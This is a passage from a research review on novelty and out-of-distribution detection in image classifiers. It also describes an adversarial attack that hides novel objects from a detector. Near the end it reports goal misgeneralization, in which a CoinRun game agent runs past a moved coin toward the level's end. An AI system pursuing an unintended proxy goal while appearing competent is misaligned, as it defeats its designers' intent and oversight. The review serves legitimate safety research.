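| Type of feature | When the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | less active | positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | more active | negative | 1.114 |
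| Negative presence | less active | negative | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | more active | positive | 0.050 |

Positive presence features account for 83 per cent of the total. Image 838 is an extreme case, but these features also account for nearly all the variation in novelty scores across the 857 images.

However, the four sums leave out any feature that barely changes when a known object of the assigned class is blurred. In the toy example, they would leave out the wheel feature for the dog class, because blurring a dog doesn't affect it. So the experiment shows that missing familiar features lower the score, but it gives little evidence on whether the other features contain a sign of novelty that the score ignores.

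More recent work on a larger network supports the main finding. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) studied a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the transformer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each class had its own core features, with almost no overlap between classes. Nature photographs that the transformer wrongly labelled as plant pots activated the core features for plant pots, but more weakly and evenly than real plant pots did. They hardly activated the core features of an unrelated class.

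Oh and colleagues built a detector that compares the pattern of activity across a class's core features with the pattern typical of that class. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, it also accepted 25 per cent of clearly different images and 65 per cent of near-OOD images, which closely resemble familiar ones. Those were the lowest error rates of the 13 methods they compared on that network, so the absence of familiar features is still a weak sign of novelty for near-OOD images.

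### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from their hypothesis. The first was that the max logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because the max logit concentrates on the features that matter for each class. It did so on all five of their tests.

| Data | Known and novel classes | AUROC, max logit | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
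| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because a later comparison ranked the detectors differently. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested detectors on 44 ImageNet models, again with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. The max logit wrongly accepted an average of 49.0 per cent of novel images, and the Mahalanobis distance 42.5 per cent. Müller and Hein then divided each list of activations by its overall length before computing the distance, which reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 34.9 per cent.

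They found that in many models the Mahalanobis distance mostly reflects this length, so an image that activates the network weakly gets a small distance whether or not it is familiar. Even a plain black picture can pass as familiar. This may explain the very low scores in 2022, because Dietterich and Guyer's novel images produced weak activations, which would have made them seem closer to the known classes.

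The ranking also depends on the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.753 for the max logit and 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. On ResNet-50, an older design, the max logit scores higher, at 0.872 to 0.740, so the first prediction does not hold in general. Müller and Hein also point out that novel objects do not always produce weaker activations. The familiarity hypothesis is compatible with both findings, since a network may lack the features of a new object however a detector combines the features it does have. But the success of a method that counts every feature suggests that features with little weight for a class are worth examining.

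The second prediction was that hiding a familiar object would make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred PASCAL images. When they blurred the known objects but not the novel ones, the AUROC for telling the two apart fell from 0.671 to 0.540. The detector was already weak, and blurring left it little better than guessing.

The third was that training on extra classes would help even if the detector ignored their scores. Dietterich and Guyer treated ten classes of CIFAR-100 as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on the ten known classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. The AUROC of the max logit over the ten known classes was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second.

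Dietterich and Guyer favour the explanation that the extra classes made the network's features more specific to particular classes, so a new object was less likely to activate them by accident. The other explanation is that the extra classes gave the network features that could represent the novel objects. After the extra training, many more features were active for only a small share of the images, and novel objects still activated fewer features than known ones did. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588 with the new features, which Dietterich and Guyer took as further evidence that the features still represented novel objects poorly. This evidence is less convincing now that Müller and Hein have shown that the distance can easily fail for other reasons.

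### When the familiar is still there

The hypothesis also implies that a detector can miss a new object next to a familiar one. The familiar object activates its usual features, so the max logit stays high and the score doesn't reflect the new object. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) tested this with photographs containing both kinds of object. Scores computed from the whole image had an AUROC of around 0.5 for distinguishing these photographs from ones with only familiar objects.

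Most benchmarks leave out scenes where new and familiar objects appear together. *In or Out?* (2023) explains that the usual tests depend on novel images containing no object from a known class, even in the background. The paper introduced a test set called NINCO, for which its creators checked 5,879 photographs one by one to make sure they met this condition. That makes the measurements cleaner, but a good score on such a test doesn't show how well a classifier handles mixed scenes, which are the usual kind outside a laboratory.

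As a remedy, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* drew a box around every object and used the largest difference between the boxes' scores. This separated mixed images better than the whole-image scores did. Tematelewo applied the max logit, among other signals, to individual animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The system reached an AUROC of 0.83 for images containing new species.

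However, a separate detector had already found the animals, and the benchmark didn't test whether that detector would find a new kind of animal. If the detector misses an animal, there is no box to score. Scoring objects separately therefore solves the problem only if a detector can recognise an unfamiliar object as an object, which is itself a modest form of understanding.

*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) shows that the approach is still in use and still causes false alarms. An object detector proposes a class for each object, and a large image model then searches for that class in the same place. If the model can't confirm the class, the system flags the object as novel. In one test picture, it flagged a chair because the chair looked more like an armchair. An object the model can't confirm may be new, but it may also be hidden or an unusual example of its kind.

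The third weakness is deliberate manipulation. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily raise the logit of at least one class and so hide a novel object. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues tested this on a small network with 20 known classes and 180 novel ones. They calculated how changing each pixel would affect the max logit, then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised it.

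Enevoldsen and colleagues found the score easy to raise. When they altered every image this way, the familiar images' scores rose too, and the detector still ranked the images fairly well. But when they altered only the novel images, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.12 after one step of the attack and to 0.01 after many small steps, so the detector rated almost every novel image as more familiar than the familiar ones. The second case is more relevant because anyone trying to hide a particular object knows which image to alter. However, the attack requires full access to the network, and the researchers tested only one dataset and one network.

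### Is the limit inherent?

Dietterich and Guyer concluded that detecting missing familiar features instead of new ones "appears to be an inherent consequence" of learning from data without the novel classes. This is plausible, since nothing in training pushes a network to develop a whisker feature if whiskers never help it tell its classes apart. But the fly's randomly wired cells produce tags for smells it has never encountered, so a system can encode something new without having learned to. A trained network might also retain information about a new object that the usual scores ignore.

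Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure what the encoder fails to account for. They used a B-cos network, whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single linear transformation that can be compared directly with the image. Their novelty score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the transformation and the image, so it is low when the two match closely and higher when the computation doesn't use some of the image. They add this to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest training images.

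Sivaprasad and Fritz tested their method on pairs of very similar classes. Adding the novelty term raised the score from 0.78 to 0.91 for telling wolves from dogs, but left it at 0.83 for telling pickup trucks from other trucks. Over eight datasets, the combined method's AUROC averages 0.946, against 0.939 for the best earlier method. They give their average as 0.953, but that doesn't match their eight individual scores. They also report up to 40 per cent fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks, although elsewhere they describe the same errors as false positives.

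For small defects such as scratches, this method avoids premise 1, because the score depends on the image itself as well as on its representation. It still faces the problem of relevance, because an encoder may leave out an unimportant background just as it leaves out a new object. For unfamiliar kinds of object, Sivaprasad and Fritz compare with the activations of a later layer instead of the pixels. They choose the layer according to the type of anomaly, so a designer has already judged which differences matter.

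*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) looks for the missing information in the last layer. Its "attenuation hypothesis" is that small weights help a network classify known objects but also suppress evidence that an object is unknown. For example, a furry toy dog on wheels might produce activations of 1, 1 and 0.8 in the dog-and-train classifier. The toy's dog logit would be 5, the same as a real dog's, because the dog class gives wheels a weight of 0. But its activations would be unusual for a dog, with a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to a real dog's.

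COSTARR takes the activations that enter the network's last layer, multiplies them by the predicted class's weights, and joins the original activations and the products into one list. It measures how similar this list is to the average list for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled max logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for unknown objects the network had confidently placed in the class. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

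The method beat the max logit on all five networks tested. On NINCO, a combined measure of classifying known objects and rejecting unknown ones rose from 0.625 to 0.699 for ResNet-50 and from 0.706 to 0.812 for Hiera-H, a more recent network. The evidence for the explanation is less consistent across networks. On ResNet-50, a version that used only the weighted features scored 0.365, while one that used only the unweighted features scored 0.681. On Hiera-H, the two versions scored 0.807 and 0.809. Most of the improvement there seems to come from comparing the whole pattern with the class average instead of adding it up, and little from the suppressed features.

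Earlier layers can also hold information that later layers lose. Karmacharya and colleagues found that the middle layers of a vision transformer separated blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs from clean ones, while in the last layer the two groups largely overlapped. For the new objects in NINCO, however, the last layer was the most informative. The middle layers are therefore better at revealing a change in picture quality than a new kind of object.

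These results refute the strong version of the claim, that a network trained without the novel classes can only detect the absence of learned features. Such a network can also detect a learned feature where it doesn't belong, such as wheels on a dog. But the results don't show that a network reliably develops features for things its training never required, so they don't rule out a weaker version of the claim.

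To get around this limit, Dietterich and Guyer proposed training a detector for "interesting image content" in general. If a region is interesting but activates few learned features, it probably contains something new. This would help detect an unfamiliar object beside a familiar one, and it would keep a blank wall from being flagged as new. But the detector needs a general notion of what is interesting, so the method would require relevance as well as encoding.

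Without that addition, the absence of familiar features signals novelty only when the new object fails to activate the old features. In the PASCAL experiment, the novel images with the weakest novelty signals activated the positive presence features of their assigned class more strongly than an average member of the class did. No familiar features were missing, so the max logit did not flag them as novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes of such failures in detectors that measure distance between features. The features may not separate the new from the known, or they may separate them along a few dimensions that the detector underweights.

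## How much of the error lies in the features, and whether larger models remove it

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of a detector's error comes from missing features and how much from features the detector underweights. Their larger claim is that detectors built on ordinary classifiers answer the wrong question.

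A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector that measures distances between features can show only that the features are unusual, and one that relies on class scores can show only that the label is uncertain. Unusual features and uncertain labels often accompany novelty, but not always. A photograph of several known objects can have an uncertain label even though nothing in it is new. When Li and colleagues used only photographs of this kind as the familiar examples, the AUROC for detecting novel photographs was only about 0.6. A classifier can also give a novel input a confident label. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

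### What an oracle finds in the features

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features separate familiar photographs from novel ones by training a classifier on examples of both, an advantage that no real detector has. They used second-to-last-layer features from four networks trained on ImageNet, and they call their linear classifier the oracle. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so training it amounts to searching for the one direction in feature space that best separates the groups. When tested on photographs it hadn't seen, the oracle still made mistakes on the harder collections. Li and colleagues attribute this remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, to "indistinguishable" features, and they believe no detector that uses those features can remove it.

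The rest of the error should then be avoidable. To find its source, they recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the most helpful directions. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the familiar and novel features together. They then computed the distance with the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and kept whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. The encoders had kept most of the information the detector needed, but the distance also included many features unrelated to the novelty.

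Reiss and colleagues described how irrelevant features bury a real difference in noise. In their model, a shift of 5 standard deviations in one feature adds 25 to the squared distance from the centre.

| Number of features | Squared distance, familiar image | Squared distance, novel image (average) | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2, give or take 2 | 27 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000, give or take 45 | 1,025 | 0.65 |

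With 1,000 features the detector does little better than guessing, but a linear classifier that used only the relevant feature would still have an AUROC above 0.999. By Li and colleagues' accounting, irrelevant features cause all of the error in this example and the encoder causes none.

Finding the helpful directions required the novel images, and those directions did not transfer to other kinds of novelty. With one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, improved detection on that collection but made it considerably worse on photographs of textures and of wild species. So a designer can't work out the right directions once and build them into every detector. This is fairly direct evidence for the weaker form of premise 4, that somebody has to decide which differences matter. It also suggests that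 the right decision depends on what the novelty turns out to be.

In other cases the features seem to be at fault. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. When they plotted the two main directions of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. Training had not required the network to separate the two. But the plot shows only two directions, and the 0.537 measures how well the Mahalanobis distance separates the images, not how well an oracle could. The features of cats and dogs may still differ in directions that neither the plot nor the distance picked up.

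### Does the oracle bound every detector?

Li and colleagues go too far when they write that no detection method can reduce the error the oracle leaves. Earlier, they describe the oracle as a "proxy" for the best possible performance. Suppose the familiar images form two tight clusters, at −3 and +3 along a single feature, and the novel images sit at 0. The oracle, a linear classifier, can only rank the images from left to right or from right to left, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A very simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster separates the familiar images from the novel ones perfectly.

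In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested how often this happens in networks that predict the properties of materials. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise novel materials from the features, in 264 combinations of network, property and type of novelty. The two had a correlation of 0.971 and an average difference in AUROC of 0.023, so curved or clustered arrangements hardly mattered. However, these networks predict a quantity and have no classes. Training an image classifier gathers its features into clusters, so the oracle may underestimate how well novelty can be detected from them.

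*MOOD* also gives an example of an encoder losing information. Some of the networks predicted a material's refractive index, and the linear classifier detected novel materials from these networks' features with an average AUROC of 0.60, and up to 1 for some types of novelty. Others predicted the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists being compressed. The classifier averaged 0.49 on their features, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues suggest that refractive index depends heavily on which elements a material contains, so the network has to retain that information. Bulk modulus depends more on coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness. The novel materials often differed clearly in composition, so the input contained the information and the encoder discarded it.

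The oracle's limit also applies only to the layer that supplies its features, the second-to-last. Detectors that use earlier layers, or compare the computation with the original image, can draw on information that this layer no longer contains. The oracle's error is best read as an estimate of how much difference is hard to recover from one layer.

However, the oracle's score is often far higher than a real detector will achieve. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) looked for signs of novelty in how a network's representation shifts when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. In one of the hardest settings, where the novel inputs were posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the trained classifier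 reached 0.88 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60. The shifts contained enough information to separate the new posts from familiar ones, but the detectors could not isolate it without examples of the new posts.

### Preparing the detector in advance

If examples of novelty help so much, one remedy is to provide some during training, for instance by adding an extra class for everything unseen. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unseen class, since they resemble cups, but failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to the familiar classes than to cups or skyscrapers.

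Outlier exposure is a related method that keeps the original classes. During training, the network also receives a collection of outliers and learns to give every known class the same probability on them. Afterwards, an input is treated as novel if its highest class probability is low. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it improved detection for most collections of new objects but not for handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the outliers used in training. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones, which is a serious drawback for any system that has to keep working in conditions such as fog.

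Both methods work well when the designers can guess roughly what the novelty will look like. For unknown unknowns, by definition, they can't.

A density model can also go wrong, even though it learns only from familiar data. It estimates how probable each input is and flags the improbable ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it flags both or neither. But if familiar and novel values are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be novel as familiar, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as novel.

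The perfect model therefore has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, whose centre lies far to the left, assigns lower probabilities to larger values and has an AUROC of 0.921, the highest any detector can reach here. So a better description of the familiar data can produce a worse detector. However, choosing to move the centre to the left requires knowing that the novel values lie to the right. If they were centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would have an AUROC of 0.079.

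The perfect model scores 0.855, well above guessing. It makes errors because it doesn't account for where novel inputs tend to occur. Flagging low-density inputs is the best strategy only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space, which is itself an easily overlooked assumption about novelty.

In another of their examples, a dataset has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a density model that distinguishes breeds rates any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. This would hurt a detector meant to flag other kinds of animal, and a cruder model with only the categories "dog" and "cat" would do better. Li and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail depends on what the user counts as novel, which is the relevance problem again.

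### What scale adds

The main reply to the argument is that large pretrained models already supply the representation a detector needs. Most of the examples so far involve networks with narrow training. Training on a large share of the pictures on the internet strongly encourages a network to learn how dogs differ from cats. If new objects are detected mainly by the absence of familiar features, as the familiarity hypothesis holds, a larger set of learned features also gives a detector more features whose absence can signal a new object.

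The most systematic evidence for this comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil's *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026). They tested 59 pairings of a pretrained model with a detection task, 51 in vision and 8 in language. They left the models unchanged and gave the detectors only familiar examples, without class labels. One detector was the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall centre. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses it to measure how steeply the density of familiar data changes around an input and how sharply it curves there. It counts an input as novel when the ratio of the two is unusual.

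The best results came from DINOv3, an image encoder that Meta trained without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 0.943 using the large version of DINOv3, close to what earlier researchers had achieved by retraining large models with class labels. The improvement over older methods is large on an easier pair, where CIFAR-10 is familiar and photographs of house numbers are novel. There, the likelihood from an earlier diffusion model has an AUROC of 0.091, because it is usually higher for house numbers than for familiar pictures. The plain Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 features has an AUROC of at least 0.98.

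Barkley and colleagues also used two harder tests, NINCO and SSB-hard, whose novel classes closely resemble the familiar ones. In these tests, the familiar classes were 200 of those in ImageNet.

| DINOv3 version | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, NINCO | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 | 0.093 |
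| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.005 |

Both detectors improve with scale, and the gap between them nearly vanishes. Barkley and colleagues infer that the choice of detector matters less as the representation improves. This seems right for these two detectors, but their similar performance doesn't show that either is close to the best possible. Both learn only from familiar data, so both may give too much weight to the same irrelevant features. At an AUROC of 0.865, the detector still rates the familiar image as more novel in about one in seven pairs of familiar and novel images.

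Larger models don't always help, either. For the house numbers, the Mahalanobis score fell slightly as DINOv3 grew, from 0.997 to 0.983. In separating film-review sentences from other text, the same detector scored 0.965 with BERT, a language model from 2018, and 0.951 with the largest of three much newer Qwen3 models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks of the same design that differed only in their training, and found that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection.

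Li and colleagues had studied the effect of scale a year earlier and were less impressed. The largest of their twelve models was a giant version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Even with this model, the oracle's error in telling ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 per cent, and the error fell extremely slowly as the models grew. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle at every size, but choosing the features with the help of novel images removed much of the difference.

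These findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Both groups found that detection improves with scale, but neither found that the error disappears. Barkley and colleagues used different novel images from the other group and did not train an oracle, so their results can't show how much of DINOv3's remaining error lies in its features.

### A test made of ImageNet's own mistakes

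The newest evidence is less favourable to scale. Some photographs in ImageNet are mislabelled because they don't show any of its 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses 655 of these from the validation set as a test, all showing an object outside the 1,000 classes that annotators could identify. One shows a Denison barb, a small aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

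Rozumnyi and colleagues then set each detector to accept 95 per cent of the familiar images and counted how many of the 655 it wrongly accepted. With ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, the best of 21 detectors accepted 80.2 per cent of them. With the largest DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion, the best detector accepted 64.4 per cent, so a roughly 260-fold increase in size removed only about a fifth of the errors.

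The test is hard by design, since every photograph in it had already fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. For another large model, the best detector accepted 65.0 per cent of these photographs and only 16.9 per cent of those in NINCO. But Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that other tests take their novel images from outside ImageNet, so a detector may be responding to the style of the photographs as well as to the objects in them. If so, the high scores on those tests come partly from detecting differences in style rather than new kinds of object.

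Some models learn from captioned images and place images and words in the same embedding space. To classify a photograph, such a model finds the class name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes and flags a photograph as novel if too much of its total similarity goes to those names.

Suppose the barb's photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "electric ray", a known class, and 0.33 to "Denison barb", one of the extra names. NegLabel divides each similarity by 0.01 and takes the exponential, so the names get weights of e³⁰ and e³³, and the second is about 20 times as large. If we ignore all other names, "electric ray" gets about 5 per cent of the total weight, and the method flags the photograph as novel. If the extra names include only unrelated things, such as "chandelier" with a similarity of 0.10, "electric ray" gets nearly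 all of the weight and the photograph passes as familiar.

The results depended heavily on the choice of names. With SigLIP2, one of the strongest models of this type, NegLabel accepted 68.9 per cent of the novel photographs when the extra names came from a general dictionary. This fell to 51.3 per cent when a language model suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, and to 6.0 per cent with the correct names. No method without the correct names got below 51 per cent.

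So SigLIP2 had encoded nearly all the differences, but the detector lacked a list of the alternatives worth considering. Of the three degrees of understanding, relevance was the one missing, since encoding was mostly in place. The language model's suggestions show that another system can provide some of that relevance, but only by drawing on its own knowledge of which things resemble each other.

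### Were the test classes new to the models?

All these scores are also hard to interpret because a class can be new to the detector, meaning that nobody included it in the familiar data, without being new to the encoder.

ImageNet-OOD, on which the oracle had more than 5 per cent error with DINOv2, takes its photographs from ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes come. *DINOv2* (2023) lists this collection, also called ImageNet-22k, among the sources of the encoder's training data. According to *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025), it makes up 40.0 per cent of the training images, and the standard ImageNet makes up another 28.8 per cent. DINOv2 had therefore probably been trained on images of many of the supposedly novel objects, although without labels. This makes the remaining error more striking, because objects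 that really were new would probably be harder.

Li and colleagues noticed the same problem in a comparison of 54 models. Detection on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models whose pretraining had included ImageNet-21k, though their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly differed. They treat this as a special case in which the training data happen to include the novelty, but it may be closer to the normal case with training sets as large as today's. *DINOv3* (2025) describes 1.689 billion images, selected from public Instagram posts to give balanced coverage of all the visual concepts on the web. The initial pool held about 17 billion, according to *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026). One training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet photographs, so the familiar classes in the harder tests were especially well represented too.

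Research on image quality has the same problem. Researchers used to test how well a model handles unfamiliar conditions by blurring or compressing images, but both distortions are already common in pictures from the web. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that high scores on the old tests no longer show whether a model generalises or has already been exposed to those distortions. It therefore introduces six new ones.

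A detector may still fail to flag objects that its network saw in pretraining. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) added a simple classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes to networks pretrained on ImageNet, then tested them on ImageNet objects outside those classes. A network pretrained with labels had an AUROC of 0.958. One of the same design, pretrained without labels using MoCo v2, had an AUROC of 0.694, although the two were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10.

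Their explanation is that pretraining with labels pulls each class into a compact group, which tends to stay clear of the regions that the new classifier assigns to its own classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the objects more scattered, and some fall inside those regions. Miyai and colleagues could detect these objects by comparing their features directly with those of familiar images, without using the classifier. The pretrained network's features still distinguished the objects from familiar images, but detecting them depended on how the detector used those features.

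### Cheap detection, or understanding paid for earlier

The results on scale may mean that novelty detection now requires little computation or preparation. ReSCOPED trains in two minutes on a single graphics card and adds about 5 milliseconds to the processing of each input for a language model with 4 billion parameters. The Mahalanobis distance is even simpler. Nobody has to label anything or say in advance what the novelty will be.

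On the other reading, the results support the argument, because detection was good only after an encoder had learned a representation in which the relevant differences were easy to find. An encoder trained on over a billion pictures, selected to cover every visual concept on the web, has already learned a great many distinctions between objects. The detector needs little additional computation because it reuses these distinctions.

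For an engineer, the first reading is the useful one. If a system needs a large pretrained encoder anyway, adding a detector takes almost no extra work, and it doesn't matter whether the encoder's training counts as understanding. A stream survey could already use such a detector to catch leaves and rocks, which are missing from the insect classifier's training data but certainly appear in the web data used to train the encoder.

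For this argument, the second reading is closer to the truth, but it also shows that premise 4 requires less than it might seem to. The people who assembled the training data did decide which differences might matter, but they did so in bulk, by aiming for variety, and didn't need to have any particular danger in mind. This is much easier than listing hazards one by one. But it gives no assurance about things that are rare or absent on the web, and unknown unknowns are most likely to be among them.

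### Photographs that CLIP can hardly tell apart

Large-scale training can leave gaps even for ordinary things. OpenAI trained the encoder CLIP to match pictures with their captions, and many vision-language systems have used it as their visual component. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of photographs that CLIP embeds almost identically although they plainly differ. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and they required each pair to score above 0.95 in CLIP's representation but below 0.6 in DINOv2's.

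They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these "CLIP-blind" pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. When a pair counted only if both answers were right, most multimodal models of the time did worse than guessing. The differences between the paired images fell into nine types, including direction, number, viewpoint and the presence of a particular feature. Larger versions of CLIP and more training data helped with only two of the nine, colour and an object's state. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits the picture whichever way the dog is facing, so training on captions does little to make the encoder record the direction.

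This is close to what premise 2 describes. If the danger were that something faced the wrong way, a detector using CLIP's embedding would score the dangerous scene almost the same as the safe one. But the pairs also support the reply that a separate detector can have its own representation, because DINOv2 distinguishes the two images in every pair. However, the search could find only differences that DINOv2 encodes, so the pairs provide no evidence about what both encoders miss.

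CLIP's encoder also keeps detail that its usual embedding lacks. The encoder produces one summary vector for the whole picture and hundreds of vectors for small patches of it, but the usual embedding comes only from the summary vector. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) found that much of the missing detail survives in the patch vectors, where a language model connected to the same encoder can use it. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) similarly recovers detail by combining features from three depths of the encoder. The loss of detail is therefore partly due to the summary vector, and a detector that used the patch vectors could avoid some of it.

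The scores of the 2023 chatbots are long out of date, but more data alone hasn't reliably closed the gap. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on images, connected it to a language model, and tested it on the same pairs. The combined model got 43.3 per cent right when the encoder had trained on 1 billion images, 48.0 per cent after 2 billion and 45.3 per cent after 4 billion.

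Tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that the summary vector was still losing useful information in 2026. They compared seven detectors that are given only the names of the known classes, using eight CLIP-type models. Only one detector used the patches as well as the summary, and it was the best choice for four of the eight models. Even so, it always accepted at least 71.8 per cent of the novel photographs.

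## A game agent that did not register the moved coin

Most of the detectors discussed so far scored photographs, so it hardly mattered how soon they flagged something new. A system that acts has to ask for help before it makes a mistake. The most direct test of whether a system can do this used CoinRun, a simple video game.

### Why the agent runs past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to jump over gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agent is a neural network that receives the current game image and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training raises the probability of actions that lead to reward.

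In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in a random place. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. During training, going right always led to the coin, so the agent earned the same reward whether it learned to go right or to get the coin. Going right is probably easier to learn. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall itself, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time.

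The agent still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this failure, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The coin therefore seems to influence the agent a little.

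### Letting the agent ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking an expert. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent played the test levels, and whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that time step. If the agent asked at every step, the expert would choose every action, so they compared methods at equal rates of asking. They ran each experiment on 1,000 environment seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its levels.

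They tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the agent's output. Two were the probability and the logit of the highest-rated action. Two more were the probability and the logit of the action the agent took, which it draws at random according to the probabilities. The fifth was entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many actions. They set the thresholds using values recorded on the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of those values.

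The agent did better with each of the five measures than without help, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it came to the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin, but there is a simpler explanation. In training, a level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little practice at choosing an action there without a coin. In the middle of a level, going right had nearly always worked, so the agent could be confident about going right whether or not it was passing a coin.

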